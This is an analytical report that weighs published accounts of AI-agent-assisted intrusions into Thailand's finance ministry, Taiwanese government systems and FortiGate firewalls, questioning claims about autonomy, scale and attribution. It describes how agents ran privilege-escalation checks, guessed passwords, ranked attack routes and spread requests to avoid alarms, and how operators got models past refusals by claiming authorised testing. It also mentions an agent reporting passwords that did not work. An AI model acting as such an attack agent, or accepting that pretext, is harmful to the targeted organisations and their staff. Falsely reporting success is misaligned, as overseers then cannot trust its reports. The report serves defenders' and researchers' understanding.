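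Hunt.io's overview describes the mail and Hadoop scripts as containing "stolen credentials". That is partly misleading, because in the detailed account the main Hadoop script used default credentials. The mail scripts contained the addresses of real ministry mailboxes, but they tested passwords built from "extracted tokens". A separate password list used abbreviations of the ministry's departments and programmes. The passwords were well-informed guesses, and Hunt.io does not report that any of them opened a mailbox.

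The operator had also collected exploits for known vulnerabilities, most of them old. Two targeted Linux privilege escalation flaws, one of which was disclosed in January 2021. Another targeted web server software that came with Windows Server 2003, and files stored with that exploit pointed to the ministry's intranet. If the operator chose these exploits after examining the network, the ministry was still running some very old software.

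### Hades

Hades is an implant, a program that intruders leave on a compromised machine so they can return and control it. It has Windows and Linux versions, and nobody had publicly described it before. Some of the 62 programs had "hades" in their names, and many others were named after ordinary parts of the operating system. Hunt.io analysed one Windows program and one Linux program and found they came from the same code. It did not analyse the other 60 individually, but they were similar in size and construction.

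Both versions let an intruder run commands, copy files in either direction, relay traffic to other machines and keep access after a restart. The Windows version can also take screenshots. Hades disguises its messages as a browser loading a web page. The operator can give it an expiry date and working hours, and it sleeps outside those hours to attract less attention. An agent that worked all night would partly defeat this precaution, but Hunt.io does not say when the agent ran its commands.

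The two samples contacted different servers, one of which was the machine where Hunt.io found the files. This is good evidence that the same operator controlled both servers. But Hunt.io does not report finding Hades on any ministry machine. Its report's title accurately calls the implant "staged", meaning ready for delivery, while the closing summary describes an implant "holding access".

### What reached the ministry's systems

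Hunt.io concludes that the operator compromised multiple ministry systems, and bases this on session cookies, web shells and access to the internal network.

The cookies are poor evidence of a login because, as Hunt.io itself explains later in the report, the software behind the committee's administration panel gives one to every visitor, including those who never log in. The operator had also saved a page from the panel's dashboard, which would be better evidence if only logged-in users can see that page.

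A web shell is a small file on a web server that runs whatever commands an intruder sends it. According to Hunt.io, one was on a ministry web server, disguised as a temporary system file. The report gives its exact location but does not explain how Hunt.io confirmed that it was there. The operator had also made two versions of another web shell for the application server, and had labelled the later one as documentation from the IT centre. Hunt.io could not confirm that either was ever installed, so the plural "deployed webshells" in its overview overstates the evidence.

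The agent's logs are the best evidence of access. They contain the output of commands run on ministry machines, including lists of services and files, which an outsider would have been very unlikely to get without some control of those machines.

| Item on the server | Evidence that it reached the ministry | Evidence of the agent's part |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised web shell | Hunt.io gives its location on a ministry server | None |
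| Web shells for the application server | Installation unconfirmed | None |
| Hadoop scripts | No successful run reported | None |
| Mailbox password tests | No successful login reported | None |
| Exploits for older flaws | No successful use reported | None |
| Hades | No installation reported | None |
| Checks for privilege escalation | Results from ministry machines | Logs of the agent's commands |
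| Search of a folder with personnel records | List of the folder's contents | Log of the agent's search, which the operator had ordered |

### The agent's five log files

The evidence of what the agent did comes from five files in one subfolder. Two contain output from LinPEAS, a free script that checks a Linux machine for weaknesses an intruder could use to gain greater rights. The first run looked for flaws in the core of the operating system, and the second also listed the services on the machine. A third file lists programs that run with more rights than the person who starts them, a common route to gaining greater rights. A fourth lists containers and files.

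The fifth file records a search through the folder of a website connected to the Office of the Permanent Secretary, which runs the ministry's daily business. The agent found ordinary office documents, staff appraisal forms and personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io does not establish whether these were confidential, and a website's folder often holds documents meant for publication.

These are early steps inside a network. In the earlier example of the accounting firm, the intruder would be on the portal machine, looking for a way to become its administrator. Hunt.io's description of the logs does not indicate that the agent succeeded. Its customised version of LinPEAS also looked for three Linux flaws from 2026, but none of the exploits Hunt.io names targets them. The agent could therefore have found a weakness that the operator did not yet have an exploit for.

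LinPEAS is also largely automated, so a person can run one command and get a long report. An agent can read that report for the person and decide what to try next, but the five files, as Hunt.io describes them, contain results and not the agent's reasoning. The log that Unit 42 recovered from the operator in Zhuhai is much more informative because it shows why the agent abandoned one product and chose another.

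Hunt.io overinterprets the repeated "broken pipe" errors in the fourth file, taking them as a sign that the agent produced more output than the server could process. Such an error usually means only that the program receiving the output stopped reading. This happens routinely when a command requests only the first few lines of a long list, and agents often use such commands to save space.

### Was the attack "largely driven" by Hermes?

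The logs cover the checks for privilege escalation and the searches for files, but not the tests of mailboxes, the attacks on the Hadoop cluster, the web shells or the delivery of Hades. Hunt.io concedes that an operator could have run all of the tools by hand, but writes that the logs "show that much of it was not", which they do not cover enough of the intrusion to support.

The logs also contain evidence that a person gave the agent orders. Hunt.io writes that the operator "instructed the agent" to go through the folder with the personnel records, and that somebody had given it the customised script. It also says the agent "assisted the operator". Hunt.io has not published the instructions, so the agent's place on the autonomy scale could be anywhere from carrying out single steps on request to carrying out whole stages.

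Hunt.io relies heavily on the fact that the operator ran Hermes in unattended mode. But the setting may have made little difference to the work in the five files, because Hermes requests approval only for certain risky commands. Listing files and checking for weak settings would mostly have gone ahead without approval in either mode.

A copy of the agent's settings also shows that somebody had connected to the server from another address in Hong Kong, but not how long they stayed or whether they were following what the agent did. Hunt.io's opening statement that agents now do such work "without anyone watching" is therefore a guess about the operator's behaviour.

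Hermes may still have done most of the work. The five files are a minimum, since the agent may have run many commands whose results the operator deleted or stored elsewhere. Their share of the 585 files, less than 1%, doesn't show how much the agent did, because one log can record hours of work and one tool can consist of dozens of files. The agent could also have written the scripts and run them in sessions that left no trace on this server. But a claim that Hermes drove the attack needs evidence of those sessions, and Hunt.io has none.

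The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* repeated the stronger claim that Hermes appeared to have orchestrated much of the operation. The entry under *Government of Thailand* in the AI Incident Database refers more cautiously to "unattended post-compromise activity", meaning work done after somebody had broken in, and this is about as much as the logs support.

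### How the attacker got in, and what was taken

Hunt.io does not know how the operator first entered the network. The agent's commands may well have gone through the disguised web shell, but somebody had to install it first, by exploiting a flaw, using a password or some other means. No evidence connects the agent with that step. Evidence of how the attacker first got in is also missing in the JADEPUFFER case.

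It is also unclear who wrote the tools. Several scripts exist in successive versions, and the operator had mailbox tests in two programming languages. An agent that tries another method whenever one fails might leave such files, but so might a person, especially one working on old machines that lack much of the usual software. Hunt.io does not claim that a model wrote the scripts or Hades, and it does not identify the model that Hermes was using. So no AI company has been able to compare the case with its own records, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for the breach in Mexico.

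The attacker's server held the names of the ministry's files and a page from its administration panel, so Hunt.io's finding of no sign that data had left the ministry's network can't be literally correct. There is no evidence that the operator copied the documents themselves, but this is only mildly reassuring. The operator could have sent stolen documents to either of two other servers that Hunt.io linked to the operation, in Malaysia and Hong Kong. Hunt.io also last copied the files on the attacker's server on 13 July, when the intrusion was apparently still going on.

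### Why 5,900 and 575 are not counts of attacks

Hunt.io used the server to look for other people running Hermes. The framework has an optional web panel for controlling the agent, which sends a recognisable signature to anyone who connects. A search of Hunt.io's records for the past month returned about 5,900 "events" with this signature. Hunt.io calls the result "a census of exposed Hermes panels".

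In a scanning service, an event is normally one observation, so the same panel can be counted many times. A panel scanned every day would produce about 30 events in a month. At that rate, 5,900 events would come from roughly 200 panels, but the real number could be much higher or lower because Hunt.io does not state how often it scans. "Exposed" means only that the panel answers from the internet, and it can still be protected by a password. The signature includes a password prompt, and the panel on the attacker's own server had one.

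A panel also doesn't show what its owner is doing. Hermes had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub by July, and many people were presumably using it to sort email or write code. Some of them put the panel on a rented server to reach it from anywhere, as an attacker would.

The second search looked for publicly readable folders of Hermes results and returned 575 hits, which Hunt.io describes as "a direct window into operator activity". Each hit is a file rather than a server, because the search listed each file name on each server separately. The server in this case held five such files. If that were typical, the 575 files would come from about 115 servers.

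Investigators might find more intrusions by opening these files and reading what the agents did. Hunt.io does not report having read the whole collection, so an unread file could contain stolen passwords or something harmless, such as a student's homework. Hunt.io also has a reason to advertise the searches, since it sells access to the data and ends its report by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

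### The evidence for a Chinese-speaking operator

Hunt.io believes, with "low-to-medium confidence", that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well, based on traces on the server and in the agent's settings. It does not name a group or accuse a government.

The best clue is the password for the agent's panel, which contained "Leishen", Chinese for "thunder god". The operator probably chose the password and did not expect anyone else to read it. The operator also had an access key for FOFA, the Chinese search engine that the operator in Zhuhai used. The key is weaker evidence because people outside China also use FOFA, though someone who did not read Chinese would have less reason to choose it.

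The server's history adds very little to the evidence about who was behind the intrusion. In 2025 the server controlled machines infected with ShadowPad, a back door long associated with Chinese espionage groups. Hunt.io lists this history among the reasons for its attribution, although it had earlier dismissed the certificate from that period as unrelated to the new operation. Attackers commonly rent their servers, and a different customer may have been using this one in 2025. Its location in Hong Kong also adds little, because customers anywhere can rent a server there. The server was also running VShell, a remote-control program, but Hunt.io could not tell whether anyone had used it against the ministry.

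So the low end of Hunt.io's range seems about right. The case for espionage also rests mostly on the choice of target. A finance ministry is an obvious target for a foreign state, and the operator put a lot of effort into this one with no known demand for money. But a criminal looking for tax or payment data might have begun in much the same way.

### What Thai authorities have said

Hunt.io and Diachenko notified Thailand's national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, and the National Cyber Security Agency on 15 July. They received an acknowledgement the same day and waited seven days before publishing. The agency had already signed an agreement with the ministry in December 2025 to improve the security of the country's fiscal systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Strengthening Cyber Defense* (2025).

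The ministry had not publicly acknowledged the intrusion when The Record covered it in late July, and it did not answer the outlet's questions. Cybersecurity officials announced that week that they would strengthen the country's defences against attacks involving AI agents, but did not refer directly to Hunt.io's findings.

ThaiCERT issued a warning on 26 July, and SEC Thailand, the securities regulator, passed it on to financial firms the next day in *เฝ้าระวังการนำ AI Agent มาใช้ในการโจมตีทางไซเบอร์* (2026). The regulator's alert describes attackers using Hermes together with Hades and does not mention the ministry. The warning was almost certainly based on Hunt.io's report, which had only just made Hades public. It describes the two tools as a combination that keeps access and contacts a control server automatically, but no recovered log shows the agent using Hades. The advice is still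 sensible, and includes installing updates, separating networks, searching for web shells and requiring human approval for risky actions by a firm's own agents.

In August the National Cyber Security Agency announced that it would train specialists with Thammasat University to help it prepare for AI-era threats, according to the broadcaster Thai PBS (2026). In late November ThaiCERT warned that Thai organisations could become targets of the GT13 campaign, the news site Posttoday reported in *ThaiCERT เตือนแฮกเกอร์ระดมใช้ AI เจาะระบบ ไทยเสี่ยงตกเป็นเป้า* (2026).

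In November, after passenger data leaked from a Thai Airways supplier, the finance ministry's permanent secretary, Lavaron Sangsnit, spoke about the ministry's own security. Lavaron, who heads the office whose web folder the agent had searched, said that attackers now used AI instead of people and that the ministry's important data systems, such as those for tax collection, could not be breached. Posttoday's 11 November 2026 report of his comments does not mention the July intrusion.

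No organisation can honestly promise that its systems are impossible to breach. But Lavaron's assurance does not necessarily contradict Hunt.io, which did not report that anyone had reached the tax systems. He also said that hackers look for weak points around well-protected data, and that the ministry had to find and close them even where they held nothing important. An old web server with a hidden web shell would be such a weak point.

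The Thai government has been more open about another breach. On 3 December a minister in the Prime Minister's Office announced that hackers had entered its systems and obtained data from the Department of Consular Affairs, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Tayland Başbakanlık Ofisinin bilgi sistemlerine siber saldırı düzenlendi*. Nothing links that breach to the one at the finance ministry or to an AI agent.

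## The intrusion into Taiwan's government systems in July 2026

A day after the first public report, Taiwan's government confirmed that hackers had used AI agents against its agencies. Thailand's finance ministry did not answer questions about the intruder in its own systems.

That report came from Dream, an Israeli cyber defence company, which on 12 August 2026 published an analysis of an attacker's exposed workspace. The workspace recorded four days of attacks on an Asian government that Dream did not name. The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese. On 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said it had investigated July attacks from overseas in which hackers combined manual operations with AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, Reuters, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

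Nearly all the detail comes from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by another security company, Tenable, presents Dream's figures as if the ministry had confirmed them. In the statement Reuters reported, the ministry confirmed the attacks and the use of agents but gave no count of systems, accounts or records.

### An archive of 1,395 files

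Dream found the archive online during routine monitoring of criminal activity, according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. The archive held 1,395 files, about 160 megabytes, which documented 12 waves of attack between 1 and 4 July. The operator had built a framework from Hermes and OpenClaw that ran up to eight sub-agents at a time. TechRadar's summary mistakenly calls these sub-agents "eight open-source AI models", but Dream did not identify the model or models behind them.

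According to the archive, the framework mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked the passwords of 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. Reuters reported that the records belonged to Taiwan's justice ministry. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) also lists a complete export of a user database, internal database passwords and the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to the government's login system.

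Cardiet (2026) points out in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* that the counts come from the framework's own reports. That is a reason for caution, because in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude had reported passwords that did not work. But Dream checked one important figure itself, the share of cracked accounts that opened internal systems. The archive also contained data from the targets, which is better evidence than an agent's report of success.

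According to Cardiet, who manages threat research at the security company Vectra AI, Dream's spokesperson told CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of "the entity's systems", and declined to name the entity. This fits the rest of Dream's account if the entity was one of the organisations that the framework only scanned, but if it was the government that lost the personnel records, it contradicts Dream's own post, which described "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure".

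### From a public web page to personnel records

The framework started with a government web portal. It read the code that the portal sends to every visitor's browser and found the addresses of other services and details of the national single sign-on system, which lets people log in once to use many systems. From these details it worked out which systems were connected and how each one accepted logins. Cardiet notes that nothing had been broken at this point, and that any professional tester does the same in the first hour of a job. The 21 systems are therefore the ones the framework had identified, and it may have entered far fewer.

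The portal's code also contained a link to a public website with instructions for connecting to the sign-on system. The agents followed it, copied the instructions, downloaded two sample programs and searched them for unknown flaws. Dream called this a fully autonomous decision, according to Tenable. It is the clearest example of the agents' initiative, but none of the flaws they found in the samples led to a confirmed exploit on the live systems.

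The agents got in through simpler mistakes. Some interfaces left over from testing gave a valid logged-in session to anyone who requested one. Another interface accepted login passes without checking that they were genuine. Others returned data without requiring a login, and one of these supplied staff usernames.

Once they had usernames, the agents turned to an employee portal. They got into 85 accounts by guessing passwords based on employee numbers and solving the picture puzzles meant to block automated logins. The portal itself was an office system of little value, but the sign-on system let its users into internal systems without a second proof of identity. The intruders moved laterally this way with 84 of the 85 accounts and gained access to dashboards and personnel data.

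Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who examined Dream's report for TechRadar, found that none of the confirmed ways in used a previously unknown flaw. Tenable concluded that the campaign did not rely on any single catalogued vulnerability. Installing updates might therefore not have stopped it. Removing the test interfaces, checking the login passes and requiring a second proof of identity would have closed the routes that worked.

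An ordinary script could have guessed the passwords. Hogue-Spears accepts that scanners have tested thousands of addresses at machine speed for twenty years, but considers the way the agents linked the steps new. The agents used a cracked account to open a new session, and from there reached parts of the network that the account had never used. A script can do this too if its author already knows how the systems are connected, but the agents had to find that out as they went.

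It is doubtful that the intruders left a way to get back in. Hogue-Spears found that the summary of Dream's report says they installed back doors, but the report's detailed account says a login requirement blocked the web shell. The detailed account deserves more weight because it describes what happened to a particular file.

### The nuclear agency and the energy companies

The framework later targeted other organisations, which several accounts describe as the intrusion spreading. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that it "moved into connected organisations", and TechRadar wrote that it "hit" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

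Dream's wording is narrower. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream's list of the additional targets, followed by the words "scanning them all in parallel". The framework was looking for incorrect settings, exposed administration pages and flaws it could exploit.

| Target | What the framework did | Breach reported by Dream |
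|---|---|---|
| Justice ministry | Took personnel records | Yes |
| Nuclear safety agency | Scanned for weaknesses | No |
| At least seven energy companies | Scanned for weaknesses | No |
| Suppliers of government IT | Scanned for weaknesses | No |
| A government email system | Scanned for weaknesses | No |

A scan can still do harm later because it gives the operator a list of weak points to return to. The archive covers four days in July, so it would not show a later break-in. But nobody has produced evidence that the agents entered a nuclear or energy network, and a nuclear regulator's office website would in any case be well separated from reactor controls.

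### How the framework ranked its routes

The framework, which had eight sub-agents, ranked 14 possible routes to determine what to try first, and revised the ranking as results came in. Each route was a chain of steps leading to something valuable. According to SecureWorld, one layer of scoring rated how likely each finding was to be real, and a second used those findings to score whole routes.

The first layer was Bayesian, meaning it started with an estimate of how likely a suspicion was to be true and adjusted that estimate based on the evidence. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much more often that evidence appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false.

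As an example with invented numbers, suppose the framework is checking whether a staff portal has easily guessed passwords, and 20 out of 100 such portals do. A scan flags 80 percent of the weak portals and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. If it flags this portal, the chance that its passwords are weak rises from 20 to 67 percent. The agents then try a few guesses. This attempt fails half the time on a weak portal and always on a sound one. If it fails here, the chance drops to 50 percent.

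| Evidence so far | Weak portals | Sound portals | Chance that this one is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| The scan flags it | 16 | 8 | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| A few guesses fail | 8 | 8 | 8 of 16, or 50% |

If another route stayed at 60 percent throughout, the portal would rank above it after the scan and below it again after the failed guesses. The framework would then send its agents down the other route first, but it could still return to the portal later, unlike a simple script that crossed off every failed attempt.

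According to SecureWorld, the framework scored a whole route by multiplying the share of steps already confirmed by the estimated probability of an insurmountable obstacle. Taken literally, that would favour the routes most likely to be blocked, so the second number was presumably the probability that there was no such obstacle. A route with three of its four steps confirmed and a 20 percent chance of being blocked would then score 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent. If the agents confirmed the fourth step and reduced the chance of an obstacle to 1 percent, the score would rise to 99 percent.

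This second score is a rule of thumb, not a probability. A route with nine of its ten steps confirmed starts with a high score even if the missing step is the hardest. SecureWorld does not report where the framework's starting estimates came from. If a language model supplied them, the scores would look precise but still rest on guesses.

Before using the cracked accounts to reach internal systems, the framework gave that route a 99 percent chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts (98.8 percent) got through. This is the most impressive evidence for the method, and SecureWorld treats it as validation, but the two percentages may measure different things. The first was the estimated chance that the route would work, and the second was the share of accounts for which it did. The accounts also all passed through the same sign-on system, so once one had succeeded, most of the others were likely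 to follow, which makes the result closer to one correct prediction than to 84. A fair test of the ranking would compare the scores of all 14 routes with what happened on each.

### Waves, sub-agents and research sessions

In each wave, the framework gave every sub-agent its own target or technique. One could look for open interfaces on one system while another guessed passwords on another. Each sub-agent has less text to read because it only needs to know about its own part of the campaign, and one blocked agent does not hold up the others.

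Many security systems raise an alarm when too many requests come from one address. Hogue-Spears also said that a group of agents can avoid this by spreading its requests over several addresses and sessions, so that none exceeds the limit. He advises defenders to watch what an account does next on other systems, since a single request may look like a routine security scan.

Between attacks, the framework ran research sessions called "Learning Cycles". The agents searched vulnerability databases, GitHub and security publications for techniques that suited the target government's software, then used what they found in the next wave. A model's training covers a good deal about common software, but it may not include recent flaws, and nothing prompts the model to connect an obscure technique with a particular login system until it encounters that system.

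Tenable regards the sessions as evidence that the agents were really adapting, since a prewritten script would already have contained its techniques. That seems right about the agents' behaviour. It is less clear how much the research contributed to the break-in, because an attacker does not need to look up how to guess passwords from employee numbers or use an interface left open to everyone.

The framework also checked its own findings and discarded seven as false during the campaign. In one case, the agents identified an apparent way to send commands to a database through a web page, then traced the result to an email server that had been slow to answer. According to the framework's logs, a finding counted as confirmed only after six rounds of "independent verification".

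This is a clear improvement on the agent that the operator in Zhuhai ran in May, which chose its target before reading what the exploit required. But if the same model carries out all six checks, it may make the same mistake each time, so six checks are not six times as useful as one. The seven discarded findings are also only the errors that the framework caught. To find the ones it missed, somebody would have to compare its remaining claims with the Taiwanese agencies' records.

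### "Fully autonomous", "near-autonomous" and "hybrid"

The strongest descriptions of the case came from the press. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the intrusion as apparently the first "fully autonomous, end-to-end" hacking operation against a government. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, considered it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

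Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but also stressed that preparing such a system "takes more work than 'just' running a model". Somebody had to adapt the framework to the task, tune the coordination between the agents and refine their decision rules.

| Source | Description | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Paganini | "Fully autonomous, end-to-end" | Minimal oversight |
| SecureWorld | "Fully autonomous" in the headline | "Minimal human steering" |
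| Dream | "Near-autonomous" | Building and tuning the system |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | A "hybrid approach" | Manual operations alongside the agents |

Dream and the ministry may both be right. The ministry could examine the systems under attack, so it may have seen manual work that isn't in Dream's archive. But Reuters does not report which steps the ministry considered manual.

Dream and the ministry also each had an interest in describing the attack as they did. Dream's strategy chief, Amir Becker, said that every government must now assume it will face such attacks, a message that is useful to a cyber defence company. For the ministry, a partly conventional attack that its agencies had already "handled" was less embarrassing than one that an AI agent had carried out by itself.

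People certainly made some of the decisions. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody had to choose whom to attack and set an objective. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, said that people had assembled the framework and had reportedly persuaded the model that the work was an authorised security test. Tenable says the agents got around the model's refusals, while SecureWorld says the operators did. Tenable also calls the method novel, but attackers had already used the same pretext in the 2025 espionage campaign and in Mexico.

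Whether a person reviewed the results between waves matters more for judging the framework's autonomy, but the published accounts don't make this clear. Dream writes that the framework could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention", which describes its capability rather than what happened in this campaign. The twelve waves in four days averaged three a day, so an operator could have read the results after each wave and approved the next one without slowing the campaign much. If nobody did, the case belongs on the autonomy scale at the level where an agent carries out several stages in a row. That is higher than the espionage campaign, in which people reviewed Claude's results between stages.

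The intrusion would come close to the top level if the framework had also decided to target the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Tenable writes that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream attributes the expansion to "the attacker", which could mean the operator, the framework or both.

The Taiwan case can be called the first only if the claim is qualified. Gambit had described Claude running commands inside Mexican government networks in February, and Hunt.io had published the Thai case three weeks before Dream's post. But people gave frequent orders in Mexico, and the Thai logs cover only a small part of that intrusion, so the Taiwan case is the best documented example of agents taking a government break-in through several stages.

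### Sixteen days before the first alert

The last recorded wave took place on 4 July. The ministry said that its monitoring units detected the abnormal attacks in July and that the National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing alerts on 20 July. That was 16 days after the last wave and 19 days after the first. The alerts came too late to prevent the thefts recorded in the archive, but they could still have helped other agencies close the same gaps.

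The ministry did not give the day of detection, so the delay has several possible explanations. Its monitors may have noticed the intrusion early and spent two weeks investigating, or they may have noticed it only around 20 July. Dream says it notified the affected organisations before publishing, and its warning could have prompted the alerts, though the date of that warning is not public. The attacks may also have continued after 4 July, and the monitors may have detected a later wave.

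The activity would have been easy to overlook. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. At that rate, more than ten million would have occurred during the four-day campaign. Most of what the agents did would also have looked ordinary, because they read public web pages and entered the internal systems with valid passwords.

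According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), the ministry found that the hackers had used backup and test systems as stepping stones. This supports Dream's account because it fits the forgotten test interfaces in the archive, and it makes it more likely that the ministry and Dream were describing the same attacks. The ministry also named OpenClaw, one of the two products in Dream's report, but its statement came a day after Dream's, so that match is weaker evidence than it would have been in July.

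The ministry said the affected bodies had finished handling the incident by 13 August. It had also issued guidelines on such attacks and strengthened monitoring across the government. It did not say whether it had informed the people whose personnel records were taken.

### What points to China

The ministry said the attacks showed clear signs of an overseas source but did not mention China. Dream did not link them to any known group. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters.

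The main clue to the operator's identity is the language in the archive. The operator's internal reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and other material was in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Dream took the switching between the two as a sign that the operator spoke Chinese. Hogue-Spears replied that only the Simplified Chinese is evidence about the attacker, because files stolen from a Taiwanese government will naturally be in Traditional Chinese.

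Even the Simplified Chinese is weaker evidence than it would be without AI. If the agents wrote the internal reports, the script may reflect the operator's instructions, possibly given to mislead investigators, or the model's default, which could easily be Simplified characters for a Chinese model. The script would be stronger evidence in messages typed by a person, but Dream has not published the files that would show whether a person or an agent wrote the text. Its report also included no indicators of compromise that other firms could compare with the tools of known Chinese groups.

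Tenable also relies on the choice of targets, arguing that a government portal, a nuclear agency and energy companies match China's known intelligence priorities. This argument fits poorly with its claim that the agents decided when to expand into new sectors. If the agents picked the nuclear agency because it appeared among the connected systems or seemed important, the choice is weak evidence of what a government wanted, but if the operator picked it to serve a government's wishes, the attack was less autonomous than Tenable suggests.

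Tenable considered three explanations: a state operation, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and a false trail laid by someone else. It judged a contractor or patriotic hacker most likely, with a state operation close behind, but acknowledged that the attribution rests on Dream alone. The operator was most plausibly a Chinese speaker, since mainland China has an obvious interest in Taiwanese officials and there was no known demand for money. The evidence for ranking a contractor above a state agency is much weaker, because both would use the same free tools and want the same records.

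## Two campaigns against many organisations at once: FortiGate firewalls and GT13

The framework used in Taiwan broke into one government and scanned its neighbours. Other attackers have targeted anyone running a badly protected product, in any country. In January and February 2026, one used commercial AI models in a campaign that took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls. In October, another got into the machines that control Check Point firewalls at 22 organisations. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems across the internet, tracks that activity as GT13 and suspects AI played a part. GreyNoise has much better evidence of agents in a third campaign, against the print-management program PaperCut.

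### How the attacker got into the firewalls

A FortiGate is a firewall between an organisation's network and the internet, and it often also lets staff connect from outside. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, reports that an attacker compromised more than 600 of these devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS researchers found the attacker's tools, plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could read. They describe the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, probably seeking money.

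The attacker scanned the internet for firewall management pages and tried common passwords on them. This worked without a software flaw because many owners had left these pages open to the internet, with a weak or reused password and no multi-factor authentication. A successful login gave access to the device's configuration file, which holds staff and administrator passwords in recoverable form and describes the network behind the firewall.

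AWS saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities, which seems right about how the attacker got in but less so about what followed. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026) describes a break-in at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker copied the firewall's configuration through a read-only support account, then probably used a Fortinet weakness catalogued in 2019 to decrypt the passwords in it, including valid logins for the company's internal network.

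The 600 devices belonged to fewer than 600 organisations. AWS noticed clusters of devices that apparently belonged to one owner or were managed by one service company for its customers. It says the attacker took over the central login systems of "multiple organizations" and copied complete password databases from some of them, but gives no number. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as extortionists often do before they encrypt a victim's files, but AWS reports no ransomware.

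According to CyberInsider's account of the attacker's own logs, one run of the attacker's software processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries, starting from a stolen configuration for each. If so, the attacker held about four times as many configurations as the number of compromised devices AWS counted. AWS's count is a minimum, and the attacker could have bought some of the files or listed some devices twice. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* (2026) calls the 2,500 "potential targets", which is more cautious, because the logs as described do not show how many of the connections worked.

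### What the models planned and wrote

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools, planned attacks and helped with daily operations, and the attacker used the other for help moving through particular networks. Once, the attacker submitted a complete map of a live victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach machines the existing tools could not access. The plans included expected success rates, time estimates and ranked tasks, and referred to academic research on hacking agents.

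Models also wrote much of the software. AWS identified the model-written code by comments that only repeated function names, careful formatting around crude logic, and failures on unusual input. The programs read the stolen configurations, connected to the victims' networks, sorted those networks by size, scanned them with two ordinary open-source scanners, and collected the results.

Other files on the server suggest that an agent did some of the work, although everything described so far could fit the lowest level of the autonomy scale, where a model only gives advice and conventional scripts do the rest. Computing reports that researchers at Cyber and Ramen found 1,402 files there, including traces of Claude and DeepSeek, and it describes two custom programs. CHECKER2 ran the connections and scans in parallel. ARXON sent the results to the models and fed their attack plans back into the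 operation. ARXON used the Model Context Protocol, as the 2025 espionage campaign did, but that does not make it an agent. If it only sent data out and stored the answers, it did much the same job as the program that sent data to GPT-4.1 in the Mexico case.

A settings file for Claude is better evidence. According to CyberInsider, the file approved in advance tools for extracting passwords, cracking them and running commands on other machines, with network credentials already filled in. In effect, the agent could use these tools unattended. The file shows what the attacker allowed the agent to do, but not how often the agent did it.

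AWS's description of the FortiGate attacker's failures suggests that an agent was not often running the intrusions. The attacker could not repair an exploit that failed or change course when conditions differed from the plan. The agent in the JADEPUFFER case did both repeatedly. An attacker with such an agent running throughout should have had less trouble, unless the model was weaker than the one in that case or refused to help.

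Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* identifies a third tool, CyberStrikeAI, a free program that connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, looked up the attacker's server at the address AWS had published and found that it had identified itself as running CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru's traffic records also show the server communicating with FortiGate devices. These findings establish that the attacker had installed the program, but not that the program chose the targets or carried out the attacks. Team Cymru last saw the program on the server on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended.

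### Patched systems and closed doors

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. Their notes record attempts to exploit several known vulnerabilities inside victims' networks, including on backup servers. Some targets had installed the fixes, some had closed the connections the attacks needed, and some ran versions that the vulnerabilities did not affect. The notes' final assessment of one confirmed victim described its most important systems as "well-protected".

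The attacker then moved on to an easier target. This made sense with hundreds of open firewalls to choose from, and it limits what we can infer from the count of 600 about the danger to any one organisation. AWS sells security services and recommends several at the end of its post, but its main advice, to take management pages off the internet and require a second proof of identity, can be followed without buying anything from Amazon.

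### GT13 and the Check Point servers

Administrators use a Check Point Security Management Server to set the rules for an organisation's Check Point firewalls. An intruder with full rights on that server can read, change or disable those rules.

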